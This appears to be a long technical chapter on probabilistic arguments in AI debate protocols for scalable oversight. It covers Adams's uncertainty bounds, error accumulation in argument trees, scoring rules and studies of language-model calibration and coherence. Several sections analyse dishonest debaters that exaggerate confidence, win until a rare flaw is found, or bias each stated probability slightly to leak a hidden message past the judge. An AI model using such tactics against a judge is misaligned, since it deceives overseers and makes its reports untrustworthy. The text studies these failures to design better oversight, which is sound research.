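Adams's sum is often needlessly high, because it counts the full uncertainty of every premise, including any that the conclusion could do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on logic gives an abstract example that can be applied to a hospital's power supply. The hospital will have power tonight if its switchboard works and at least one of two generators works. The proponent offers four premises: the switchboard works, generator one works, generator two works, and the manual is up to date. Their uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11, so the premises seem to guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 2/11.

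The conclusion follows without the premise about the manual, and dropping that premise reduces the sum to 5/11. This is still too high because it counts both generators in full, even though the hospital loses power only if both fail.

To correct for this, Adams gave each premise a weight, its *degree of essentialness*. A set of premises is *essential* if the conclusion no longer follows once the whole set is removed, and *minimal* if no smaller part of it is essential. The switchboard is a minimal essential set by itself, and the two generators form another. A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does. The switchboard has a weight of 1, each generator ½ and the manual 0. The refined theorem replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

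U(x) ≤ E(y₁)U(y₁) + … + E(y_q)U(y_q),

where E is the weight. For the hospital this gives 1/11 + ½ × 2/11 + ½ × 2/11 + 0 = 3/11, so the conclusion is at least 8/11 probable, compared with the 2/11 that the plain sum guaranteed.

The weights matter most for conclusions that can tolerate some false premises. Adams and Levine consider a telephone survey in which 1,000 people say they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% probability of being wrong. The uncertainties add up to 20, far above 1, so nothing guarantees that all 1,000 are Democrats. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 20%, because it fails only if at least 100 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is 20, and it would be higher if 100 or more were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

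That 20% holds without any assumption about independence, and Adams and Levine thought it much higher than people would intuitively expect. They used a smaller example to show how much confidence in such conclusions depends on independence. It has three premises, each with an uncertainty of 10%, and concludes that at least two of them are true. If the premises are independent, the uncertainty of the conclusion is 2.8%. In the worst case it is 15%, which happens when each of the three pairs is false together 5% of the time and no premise is ever false alone. Adams and Levine regard the assumption of independence as empirical, since logic cannot establish it. They call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if confidence in its conclusion is justified only by an assumption of this kind.

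They also suggested that people who care mainly about the conclusion should take most care to secure the premises with the largest weights. In the hospital example, that means checking the switchboard before either generator. But they cautioned that checking one premise can change the probabilities of the others, and weights calculated beforehand do not take account of that.

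## What the guarantee becomes when subclaims state probabilities

A proponent who says only that a subclaim is "very probably true" gives the challenger little to dispute. If the proponent has to state a number, the challenger can say it is too high. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one subclaim's number must still be wrong, but it may be wrong by very little.

### Putting numbers on the dispute

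Suppose a proponent claims that a spacecraft has an 82% probability of landing safely on Mars. The landing has ten stages, and all of them must succeed. For each stage, the proponent states the probability that it succeeds if the earlier ones have: the probability that the heat shield holds, then the probability that the parachute opens given that the heat shield held, and so on. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that all the stages succeed:

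P(y₁ and … and y_q) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_q | y₁ and … and y_{q−1}).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't assume that the stages are independent. Each factor is conditional on the stages before it, so the product includes the dependence between stages that a list of separate probabilities leaves out.

The ten figures must multiply to the 82% the proponent claimed. The challenger then picks a figure it considers too high, and the proponent splits it the same way. For example, the probability that the parachute opens might become the product of ten figures for the steps in opening it.

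### How small the error can be

Let bᵢ be the probability that the proponent states for part i, and aᵢ the correct one. With two parts,

b₁b₂ − a₁a₂ = (b₁ − a₁)b₂ + a₁(b₂ − a₂).

Since b₂ and a₁ are at most 1, the two products differ by no more than the two errors added together. For q parts, replace the stated figures with the correct ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the product by the error in that figure multiplied by the other factors, none of which exceeds 1. So

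|b₁b₂…b_q − a₁a₂…a_q| ≤ |b₁ − a₁| + |b₂ − a₂| + … + |b_q − a_q|.

If the conclusion is off by δ, the errors in the q parts add up to at least δ, so at least one part is off by δ/q or more. At least one error of this size is in the same direction as the conclusion's, so if the conclusion is too high by δ, some part is too high by at least δ/q.

This is the quantitative version of the rule that a false claim must have a false part. The original rule is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1. Any nonzero error is then exactly 1, so it doesn't shrink on the way down the tree.

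In the Mars example, suppose the proponent states 0.98 for each of the ten stages, but the correct figure for each is 0.91. The stated product is 0.82 and the correct one is 0.39. They differ by about 0.43, so by the inequality some stage must be off by at least 0.043. Every stage is actually off by 0.07. The inequality gives a lower figure because it must hold even when the other factors are all 1. A challenger who uses the stated figures can get a higher bound here. If every correct figure were above 0.91, their product would be above 0.39, so at least one must be 0.91 or lower, and that stage is off by at least 0.07.

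At the next level, the disputed figure is itself a conclusion. It may be off by only δ/q, so the guaranteed error in one of its parts is only δ/q². After d levels, the guaranteed error is δ/q^d. With δ = 0.4, q = 10 and d = 3, the guaranteed error in a leaf is 0.0004.

The actual worst case is almost as bad. Suppose the proponent says all 1,000 leaves are certain, but each has a probability of 99.949%. The conclusion then has a probability of 60% instead of 100%, even though each leaf is off by only about 0.0005. Splitting claims into fewer parts at a time doesn't help, because only the total number of leaves matters. Ten rounds of splitting every claim in two produce 1,024 leaves and almost the same guarantee.

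The error in a real argument may be much larger than these minimums. All of it can come from a single leaf, as it did from the third bridge on the lorry's route.

Conditional probabilities can make it easier to find an error that is small in each separate probability. In the 100-ticket lottery, a proponent who gives every ticket a 100% chance of losing is off by only 1 percentage point on each, but by 100 points on the conclusion that they all lose. If the proponent has to state conditional probabilities, one of them is the probability that ticket 100 loses given that the other 99 have lost. The correct value is zero, so the proponent's 100% is easy to challenge. However, the judge has to assess that ticket on the assumption that the other 99 lost, which had only a 1% probability. This is simple for lottery tickets, but it would be much harder to assess one scientific claim on the assumption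 that 99 doubtful ones are true.

### What the judge can resolve

A judge who cannot tell 99.95% from 100% cannot settle a dispute about a leaf that is off by 0.0005. If h is the smallest error the judge can detect, the guarantee is useful only when δ/q^d is at least h, so the tree can have at most δ/h leaves. If the conclusion is off by 0.4 and the judge can detect an error of one percentage point, the limit is 40 leaves.

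Asking many judges can help detect smaller errors. Suppose they answer independently, and each says yes with probability p. The share of yes answers among r judges typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/r), which is at most 1/(2√r). So unless p is close to 0 or 1, detecting an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² judgments. 1/ε² is about 540 for the error of 0.043 in the Mars example, and about six million for an error of 0.0004.

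Sampling requires fewer answers when the probability is near certainty. If the proponent states 100% and the correct figure is 99.949%, a single "no" refutes the stated figure, and about 5,900 answers give a 95% chance of getting at least one "no".

But when the error is spread evenly over the leaves, following a debate down to one leaf saves the judges no effort, because they could have checked the whole argument for the same effort. They would answer all 1,000 leaves once and count the run as a success if every answer was yes. If the true probability of success is 60%, six runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and they take 6,000 judgments.

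Adding judges reduces only the random part of the error. If all the judges tend to overrate published studies by one percentage point, the average of six million answers will still contain that one-point error.

### A debate with a random judge

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents a protocol for judges who disagree with one another. It models human judgment as picking a person at random and asking for their answer, so each question has some probability of receiving a yes.

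In this non-recursive protocol, the proponent writes out its whole argument as a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgment, and claims that the computation outputs yes with probability at least 2/3. If the claim is false, the actual probability is below 1/3.

At each step, the proponent states the probability that the next symbol is 1, given the earlier symbols that step depends on. The debaters then draw the symbol with that probability. To do this, each contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. The result is uniformly random if either debater's number is, so neither can control the draw alone. If the challenger never objects, the last symbol is the verdict. If it objects, the debate stops at that step, and the judge samples human answers to test that one probability.

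Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proponent excludes one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would say it has such a flaw. When the challenger objects, the judge asks human raters, and the proponent wins if the share who say the study has such a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

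The number of raters depends on how close is close enough, and here the accumulation of small errors returns. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, errors of about 1/T at each of T steps can change the final probability by an amount that doesn't shrink as T grows. So they assume that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, which limits how far small changes in the human answers can move the result. Write M for the computation, O for the source of human answers, and O′ for any other source. The condition is

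sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where x ranges over the inputs to the computation and z over the questions put to people. "Sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the values if there is no largest. In words, if no human answer changes in probability by more than ε, the probability of a final yes changes by less than Kε.

Equivalently, if the final probability is off by δ, at least one step is off by more than δ/K. This has the same form as the guarantee for products, with K in place of the number of leaves. Every computation of T steps satisfies the condition for some K at most proportional to T, so the condition helps only when K is much smaller than T.

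Two ways of summarising a survey show how much the effect of small errors can vary. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. If each person's probability of answering yes changes by at most 0.001, the expected share of yes answers also changes by at most 0.001. But if each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recorded wrongly, the XOR of the answers (whether the number of yes answers is odd) is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a statistic is almost meaningless, since an error about one person can reverse it.

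Under the Lipschitz condition, an honest proponent of a true claim provably wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever the challenger does. A proponent of a false claim wins with a probability of at most 2/5 against an honest challenger. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. Each debate needs O(K²) human answers, meaning at most a fixed multiple of K², because the judge has to detect errors of about 1/K, which takes about K² samples. The protocol therefore saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T, where T is the length of the argument. If K stays constant, the number of human answers doesn't depend on T.

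That constant is very large in the proof. Let m be 150K, rounded up to a whole number. The judge takes 192m² ln 100 samples and rules against the proponent if their average differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(4m). With K = 1, the tolerance is about 0.0017, and the judge needs about 20 million answers. A smaller number might also be enough for the proof, and the team's computer-checked version uses different constants. But even 1/ε² at that tolerance is 360,000. The theorem shows how the number of answers needed grows with K, but it is not a practical estimate of how many a real debate would need.

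An honest challenger objects only when the stated probability differs from its own estimate by at least 1/(2m), which leaves room for noise in both its own samples and the judge's. Smaller errors can pass at every step, but the Lipschitz condition keeps their combined effect small. If every stated probability is within 1/m of the correct one, the final probability moves by less than K/m, which is at most 1/150.

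This approach requires the proponent to write out every step and the challenger to check them all, using its own simulation of human judgment. Li and colleagues note that if the judge's answers are not random, the same approach can settle a recursive tree with one human answer. It still takes time of order q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases. The proponent also cannot hide a flaw in a subclaim too large to check, since every step is small enough to judge directly.

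### Errors that the judge lets pass

A proponent can exploit the permitted errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) analyses a proponent that wins its debates honestly enough but also tries to convey something else. In the paper's example, the proponent correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses its evidence to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the judge was not asked to decide the cause.

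The mathematical version uses the protocol with a random judge. The hidden message Q is either +1 or −1, and the proponent shifts every stated probability by a small amount Δ in the direction of Q. Holland and colleagues proved that if Δ is below 1/(16m), the proponent's chance of winning against an honest challenger stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's probability of ending in yes. Small errors therefore have little effect on the verdict when the computation is Lipschitz, even if they are all in the same direction.

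An observer can still infer Q from a long enough transcript, because each symbol is slightly more likely to be 1 when Q is +1. The information revealed about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about Q. The proof assumes that Q is initially uncertain and that the probability at every step is between 0.01 and 0.99.

With K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. For an argument of 1,000 steps, Δ²T is below 0.0002. The leak therefore matters mainly for very long transcripts, or for a protocol with a much looser tolerance than the proof's.

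Holland and colleagues propose a remedy that addresses the accumulation of errors more directly, by letting the challenger object to the last W steps together. The judge then samples human answers for each of those steps and sums their signed differences from the stated probabilities. Random errors partly cancel in the sum while a steady bias builds up, so the test catches a bias of 1/(m√W). A proponent with such a bias wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest proponent of a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5.

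If the proponent's steps are all slightly biased in the same direction, a challenger can dispute the bias as a whole instead of relying on one bad step. It cannot do this in a recursive debate that follows a single path. Pooling steps still requires many samples, however. To catch a bias of 1/(16m), the window must cover 256 steps, and the judge then needs about 560 times as many answers as for a dispute over one step.

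### Whether there is a true probability to miss

All of this assumes that a stated probability can be off by some amount, but one can object that a single event has no correct probability to compare it with. The spacecraft will attempt only one landing. If one engineer gives it an 82% chance of success and another gives it 39%, neither outcome will prove either of them wrong. Test records might support 91% for the parachute, but that figure depends on which tests one counts, such as those at a similar speed or those with the same fabric. Claims about settled facts, such as whether a drug works, raise the same problem.

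The inequality still holds despite the objection, because it applies to any two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list can be the proponent's figures and the other the challenger's. Suppose the proponent gives the landing a probability of 0.82 and the challenger gives it 0.39, each by multiplying ten conditional probabilities. They must then disagree by at least 0.043 about at least one stage. A recursive debate can therefore always trace a disagreement to a subclaim. The objection does apply to the last step, where the judge has to decide whose figure is better, and the protocols handle that step in different ways.

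Doubly-efficient debate uses the share of people who would say yes as the probability, and that share exists even for a one-off question. Whether a particular caffeine study is flawed may not be a matter of chance, but 75% of raters might still say it is flawed. The conditional probabilities also have a clear meaning, because each one depends only on symbols that the debaters have already drawn. However, the protocol measures opinion, so if 80% of raters make the same mistake, a proponent who states 80% for the mistaken answer is exactly right by the protocol's standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle a judge who is wrong about some questions. Their model also treats uncertainty due to real randomness and uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge alike, and they suggest looking for a way to separate the two.

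In Li and colleagues' protocol, the proponent answers yes or no instead of stating a probability, so a wrong answer has an error of 1. This gives the judge a definite answer to check, but a proponent who is 90% sure of a subclaim cannot express the remaining doubt.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later work on prover-estimator debate, the correct answers are again yes or no, but the challenger states probabilities for them. A stated 90% is then always off, by 10 points if the answer is yes and by 90 if it is no. So they consider many questions together and require that, on average, the proponent be unable to tell the stated probabilities from the correct answers. Suppose the challenger gives 90% to each of a thousand subclaims, and 900 of them are true. If the proponent cannot tell which 100 are false, it has no error to exploit. Scoring rules, which reward a forecaster according to how events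 turn out, likewise need no true probability for a single event.

This standard answers the objection but changes what the guarantee covers. A debater can meet it on average and still be badly wrong about the one landing the judge cares about.

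## Calibration, scoring rules and dependent subclaims

When two debaters give different probabilities for the same subclaim, the judge needs a rule for deciding who did better. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that the obvious rule, picking whoever was closer to the outcome, rewards overconfidence. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, and so wins 98% of the time. Training that rewards wins would teach the system to exaggerate its confidence.

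### Scoring by the size of the difference

Their remedy is to measure how much better one answer was than the other. Under the logarithmic rule, each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, measured in *nats*. A perfect score is 0, and every other score is negative. A debater's payoff is its own score minus its opponent's.

If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.020 nats. If it is false, the honest debater had given that outcome 2% and the dishonest one only 0.01%, so the honest debater gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 nats. On average the honest debater gains

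0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.020 ≈ 0.086 nats.

Over 100 debates, the dishonest debater can expect to win 98 and gain about 2 nats from them, but lose 10.6 nats in the other two. Barnes and Christiano therefore train the debaters to maximise their expected score. If the training counted only who scored higher in each debate, the original problem would return.

To see why honesty pays under this rule, suppose a debater believes a claim has probability p and reports r. Its expected score is

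p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, negative when r is above p, and zero when they are equal. The best report is therefore p itself. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. Subtracting the opponent's score does not affect the result, because that score does not depend on r. The expected cost of reporting r instead of p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

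p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which gives the 0.086 nats above.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a debater's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rather than the logarithm of that probability. If it believes a claim is 98% probable and reports a probability of r, its expected score is 0.02 + 0.96r. This is highest at r = 100%, so this rule also rewards exaggeration. A rule that deducts the squared distance between the report and the outcome is proper, but in the same example it gives an honest debater an average advantage of only 0.0004 over one who reports 100%. The logarithmic rule penalises confident errors far more heavily, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a debater who reports 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many nats. A training system would therefore have to keep reports away from 0% and 100%.

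The rule also needs an outcome to score against, which in a debate the judge provides. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly expanded, the largest disagreement about a leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. They found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. The logarithmic rule gives a similar threshold. If the honest debater says 99.99% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater has the higher expected score only when the judge gives the claim a probability above 99.3%.

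### Calibrated parts and a false whole

A debater is *calibrated* if, of the claims to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out true. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody has any idea which. A debater that gives each a 90% probability is calibrated, because nine of the ten are true. Yet the claim that all ten are true is certainly false, as in the lottery paradox.

The same ten probabilities of 90% would also be consistent with a 35% probability for the conclusion if the subclaims were independent, or 90% if they were always all true or all false together. Scoring each subclaim separately does not solve this. A debater who doesn't know which subclaim is false maximizes its expected score by giving each one 90%. A dishonest proponent can do the same and still maintain that the conclusion has a probability of 35%, or even 90%. The two debaters then receive identical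 scores, although one of them knows that the conclusion is false. They disagree only about how the subclaims depend on one another, which the separate probabilities don't show.

### Conditioning each answer on the earlier ones

Barnes and Christiano noticed this problem in arguments with just two subclaims. The dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest debater's answer is wrong. The honest debater is confident in its answer for other reasons, so it believes A and B cannot both be true, but it doesn't know which one is false. Giving each claim a 50% probability does not express this belief, because a judge who multiplied the two probabilities would conclude that the dishonest argument had a 25% chance of being right.

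The proposed remedy is to make each answer conditional on the proponent's earlier answers. The honest debater says that A has a probability of 50% and that B has a probability of 0% if A is true, so the product of the two probabilities is now zero.

With ten subclaims, the challenger gives the first a probability of 9/10. If the first is true, the false one is among the remaining nine, so the second has a probability of 8/9. The figures continue with 7/8, 6/7 and so on down to 1/2 for the ninth and 0 for the tenth. Their product is

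9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

A proponent who wants a higher product must disagree with at least one of these figures, and the scoring rule can measure that disagreement. Suppose the proponent treats the subclaims as independent and says 90% every time. The judge checks them in order, scores each answer and stops at the first false one. On average, 4.5 true subclaims come before the false one. The challenger's figures make every position of the false subclaim equally likely, while the proponent's make each position 0.9 times as likely as the one before. The challenger therefore gains an average of 4.5 × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.47 nats, whereas it gained nothing when the debaters answered separately.

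To collect that gain, though, the judge may have to check all ten subclaims, and a recursive debate is meant to check only one.

A more serious difficulty is that the judge may learn little from a dispute over a conditional probability. The challenger says 0% for B given A only because it is already confident that the conclusion is false, and it has no particular evidence against B. A judge who doesn't share that confidence has to settle the original disagreement to choose between the challenger's 0% and the other debater's much higher figure. Conditioning lets the challenger state its position consistently without giving the judge any evidence for that position.

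### The cost of covering every combination

When an argument has ten subclaims and all must be true, the debater needs only ten conditional probabilities, each assuming the earlier subclaims are true, because the argument fails if any subclaim is false. When only a majority must be true, the argument can still succeed after a false subclaim, so the debater also needs probabilities for cases where some earlier subclaims are false. The debater then needs one probability for the first subclaim, two for the second, four for the third, and so on, which adds up to 1,023 for ten subclaims and more than a million for 20.

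Brown-Cohen and colleagues face this difficulty in prover-estimator debate, where the challenger gives a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. Their bound on the challenger's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), so each additional subclaim makes it about eight times as large. They therefore assume that the width, q, doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The challenger can give fewer probabilities if the dependence between subclaims has a known structure, for example if they depend on one another only through a common source, but then the debaters need to agree on that structure.

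### How the advantage shrinks in a large tree

A proper scoring rule guarantees the honest debater an advantage on average, but the advantage may be too small to train on. Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves, exactly one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The debate reaches a leaf at random. The honest debater says the leaf has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and the dishonest debater says 1 in 1,000,000.

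In 999 debates out of 1,000, the leaf is true and the dishonest debater gains about 0.001 nats. In the remaining one, the honest debater gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The honest debater's average advantage is 0.0069 − 0.0010, or about 0.006 nats per debate. It takes about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the false leaf at least once, and the dishonest debater wins every debate until that happens.

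The average advantage is inversely proportional to the size of the tree. If the tree has a million leaves, one of them false, and the dishonest debater again understates the risk by a factor of 1,000, the honest debater's advantage is about six millionths of a nat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about recursive debate in which the subclaim is chosen at random. If each of d splits produces q subclaims, the challenger needs q^d debates on average to catch a single flaw.

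More errors in an argument help the honest debater, but only in proportion to their number. Barnes and colleagues describe an argument that the debaters repeatedly split in half, where the honest debater has to choose a half at random. Each choice discards about half of the remaining errors. With eight errors and ten splits, for example, the expected number left is 8/1,024, so the debate will almost certainly end at a leaf with no error.

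The dishonest debater can also exaggerate less. To claim that the 1,000-leaf argument is about 90% likely to be free of errors, it only needs to say that each leaf has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. The honest debater's average advantage then falls to about 0.0014 nats.

Judge errors reduce the advantage further, because the rule rewards debaters for predicting the verdict. If a judge gets 1% of leaves wrong, it will call about 1.1% of leaves false when one in 1,000 is false, and 1.0% when none is. In the first case, a debater who predicts 1.1% has an advantage of only about 0.00005 nats over one who predicts 1.0%.

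Barnes and Christiano also deduct a small part of a debater's score each time it chooses the next subclaim, to stop it from prolonging the debate indefinitely. An honest debater who expects to gain only 0.006 nats by continuing has no incentive to do so if the deduction is larger than that.

### Calibration on single answers

A scoring rule can encourage a debater to report what it believes, but those beliefs may still be inaccurate. The evidence on language models' calibration is most encouraging when they answer one question at a time. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering were consistently better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts.

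*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, but overconfidence varied between sets of questions. On one set with four levels of difficulty, it increased as the questions became harder. In a debate, the challenger looks for doubtful subclaims, so a debater could be well calibrated over a whole argument and still be overconfident about the few subclaims the challenger disputes.

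Models may be worse at judging combinations. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) asked 16 models to predict their own success on 112 tasks, each of which needed skills from two different domains. Every model averaged more than 73% confidence but got less than 54% of the tasks right. Predicting their own performance may differ from judging claims in an argument, though. Many of the models, such as Llama 3.1, are also well behind the current frontier.

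### Whether the probabilities fit together

Probabilities are *coherent* if together they satisfy the laws of probability. A model can be calibrated on each form of a question and still be incoherent. For example, it might give 70% to "the claim is supported" and 60% to "the claim is not supported" for the same case.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. For the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B, it was off by 12.2 points when the model wrote its probabilities out, and by 29.3 points when the team read them from its internal probabilities for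 "yes" and "no". Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average, rather than 100%. The ten subclaims with one false among them are similar, because the answers again constrain one another and a model that assesses each one separately can violate that constraint.

Another test is the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" can never be more probable than A. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on 50 items in English. Three never broke the rule, and the other two broke it on 5% and 10% of items. But the rule is a weak requirement, because a model that gave 90% to each of ten independent subclaims and 89% to their conjunction would pass, although the correct figure for the conjunction is about 35%.

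Wording can matter even for this simple rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked Jev which is more probable, that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original wording of this well-known puzzle, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version. Jev may have learned the puzzle without learning the rule behind it, although one pair of wordings is weak evidence for that.

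### Claims made of several parts

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, came closest to the calculation that a recursive debate requires. Some test items were claims that were true only if all their parts were true. One example was the claim that an invented publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that this author writes about certain subjects. The model was given reports on these parts from sources of varying reliability.

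In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of the whole claim, the probability of the part linking the others, and the probability of the whole claim if that part was true and if it was false. The second and third sets of answers imply a value for the first. In the example, the linking part has a 48.7% probability of being true, and the whole claim has a probability of 93.9% if that part is true and zero if it is false, which implies about 46% for the whole claim. Potash ran a similar check using the reliability of a source instead of the linking part.

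The table gives the average gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the implied one for these claims. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

| Model | All probabilities stated | Described in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.17 | 0.64 |
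| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The best models were nearly coherent when they had all the numbers. Every model did worse when the items used phrases such as "almost always correct", which are closer to how people argue. Near 50%, the gaps in the last column correspond to about 4 to 19 percentage points.

No simple correction would remove the gaps. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, but Gemini tended to give it a lower one. Averaging answers over reworded versions of the questions would remove most of GLM's inconsistency across the test as a whole, but much of Gemini's would remain. Potash found no evidence that longer reasoning about the same question made a model more coherent.

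Splitting a claim also did not usually improve accuracy. Across all items, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. In every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors. An opponent could therefore treat a gap as a sign of error without knowing the right answer, but the gap would not show which of the probabilities to dispute.

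These results cover a much easier range of probabilities than a large debate would need. Potash chose items whose correct probabilities were between 10% and 90%, and counted any answer above 99% as 99%. Jev reports probabilities to only two decimal places, so it cannot output 99.9%. In the tree of 1,000 leaves, the honest debater's whole case is that a leaf is 99.9% likely to be true, rather than 99.9999% as its opponent claims.

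## Which subclaim a challenger should attack

A challenger usually has some idea which subclaims are weak and which ones the conclusion doesn't need, and picking a leaf at random ignores this knowledge. It might instead attack the least probable subclaim, the one on which the debaters' estimates differ most, the one whose failure would most change the conclusion, or the one with the largest product of error and influence.

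### Four rules applied to one argument

Suppose a proponent claims that a pill on sale relieves migraine. The claim needs premise P, that the pill contains the compound researchers tested, and it needs at least three of five studies of that compound to be right. P has a probability of 0.95 and each study 0.80, all independent. The probability that most of the studies are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942,

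so the conclusion has a probability of 0.95 × 0.942, or about 0.895.

A challenger that attacks the least probable subclaim will attack one of the studies. If it wins, the conclusion still holds if three of the other four studies are right, so its probability falls only to 0.78. Refuting P would have reduced it to zero. Choosing the least probable subclaim can even mean attacking a premise that the conclusion doesn't need, such as the premise that the manual was up to date, which was the most doubtful one in the earlier argument about a hospital's power supply.

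Now suppose the challenger's own estimates are 0.91 for P and 0.65 for each study. The largest disagreement is again about a study. Disagreement matters because a subclaim that both debaters put at 60% gives the judge nothing to decide. Doubly-efficient debate, as Holland and colleagues restate it, uses a version of this rule. The challenger can ignore influence there because the Lipschitz condition limits it, but most arguments have no such limit.

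A challenger that looks only at influence attacks P, which is a sensible choice here. But if the argument also needed the premise that the studies' participants were human, that premise would have almost as much influence as P and no realistic chance of being false.

### Birnbaum importance

The influence of a subclaim yᵢ on a conclusion x is the difference that its truth makes:

influence of yᵢ = P(x if yᵢ is true) − P(x if yᵢ is false).

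For P, this difference is 0.942 − 0. For a study, it is 0.924 − 0.778, or about 0.146. Z. W. Birnbaum proposed the measure in 1969 for the components of a system, and reliability engineers call it *Birnbaum importance*. Rausand's *Component Importance* defines it as the rate at which the system's reliability changes with the component's reliability, or equivalently as the probability that the component is *critical*, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if and only if this one does. A study is critical when P is true and exactly two of the other four studies are right, which has a probability of 0.95 × 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², again about 0.146.

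A subclaim's influence doesn't depend on how likely the subclaim is to be true, so a challenger has to account for that separately. Multiplying the influence by the probability that the subclaim is false gives what Rausand calls the *improvement potential*, which is the probability that the subclaim is false and that its falsity decides the outcome.

| | Premise P | Each study |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent's probability | 0.95 | 0.80 |
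| Challenger's probability | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Influence | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty × influence | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| Disagreement × influence | 0.038 | 0.022 |

P is the better target on both products, although it is more probable than any study and the debaters disagree about it less. The last row shows how much the conclusion's probability would fall if the judge replaced the proponent's figure for that one subclaim with the challenger's.

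Dividing the improvement potential by the conclusion's uncertainty, 0.105, gives 45% for P and 28% for each study. Rausand calls this *criticality importance*, and engineers can use it to decide which part of a failed system to repair first. Here it is the probability, given that the conclusion is false, that the subclaim is false and correcting it alone would make the conclusion true. The six subclaims' figures add up to more than 100% because several can meet this condition at once.

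If all the subclaims must be true, as in many debates, the least probable one has the most influence and the largest product of influence and chance of being false, so a challenger can attack that one. If only one of several needs to be true, influence alone is a poor guide. For example, two backup generators with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have influences of 0.4 and 0.1, but multiplying each influence by that generator's chance of failing gives 0.04 for both, because the power fails only if both generators do.

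### When the ranking changes

These calculations assume independence. If the five studies all used the same data, so that they are all right or all wrong together, refuting one refutes them all. A study's influence then rises to 0.95, and its influence times its uncertainty rises to 0.19, compared with 0.04 for P. The challenger should therefore attack a study rather than P. Adams's degrees of essentialness, which don't assume independence, also make a study the better target. P has a weight of 1 and each study a weight of ⅓, so the weighted uncertainty is 0.05 for P and 0.067 for each study.

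The ranking also depends on how the subclaims are grouped, so a proponent that controls the grouping can make a large weakness look smaller by splitting it among several subclaims. If the proponent had offered only two subclaims, P and "most of the five studies are right", the product for the second would have been 0.058 × 0.95, or 0.055, making it the better target. Listing the studies separately divides the same doubt among five subclaims, none of which looks as weak as P. But if the judge accepted the challenger's figures for all five studies, the probability of the conclusion would fall by 17 percentage points, whereas accepting the challenger's figure for P would lower it by fewer than four.

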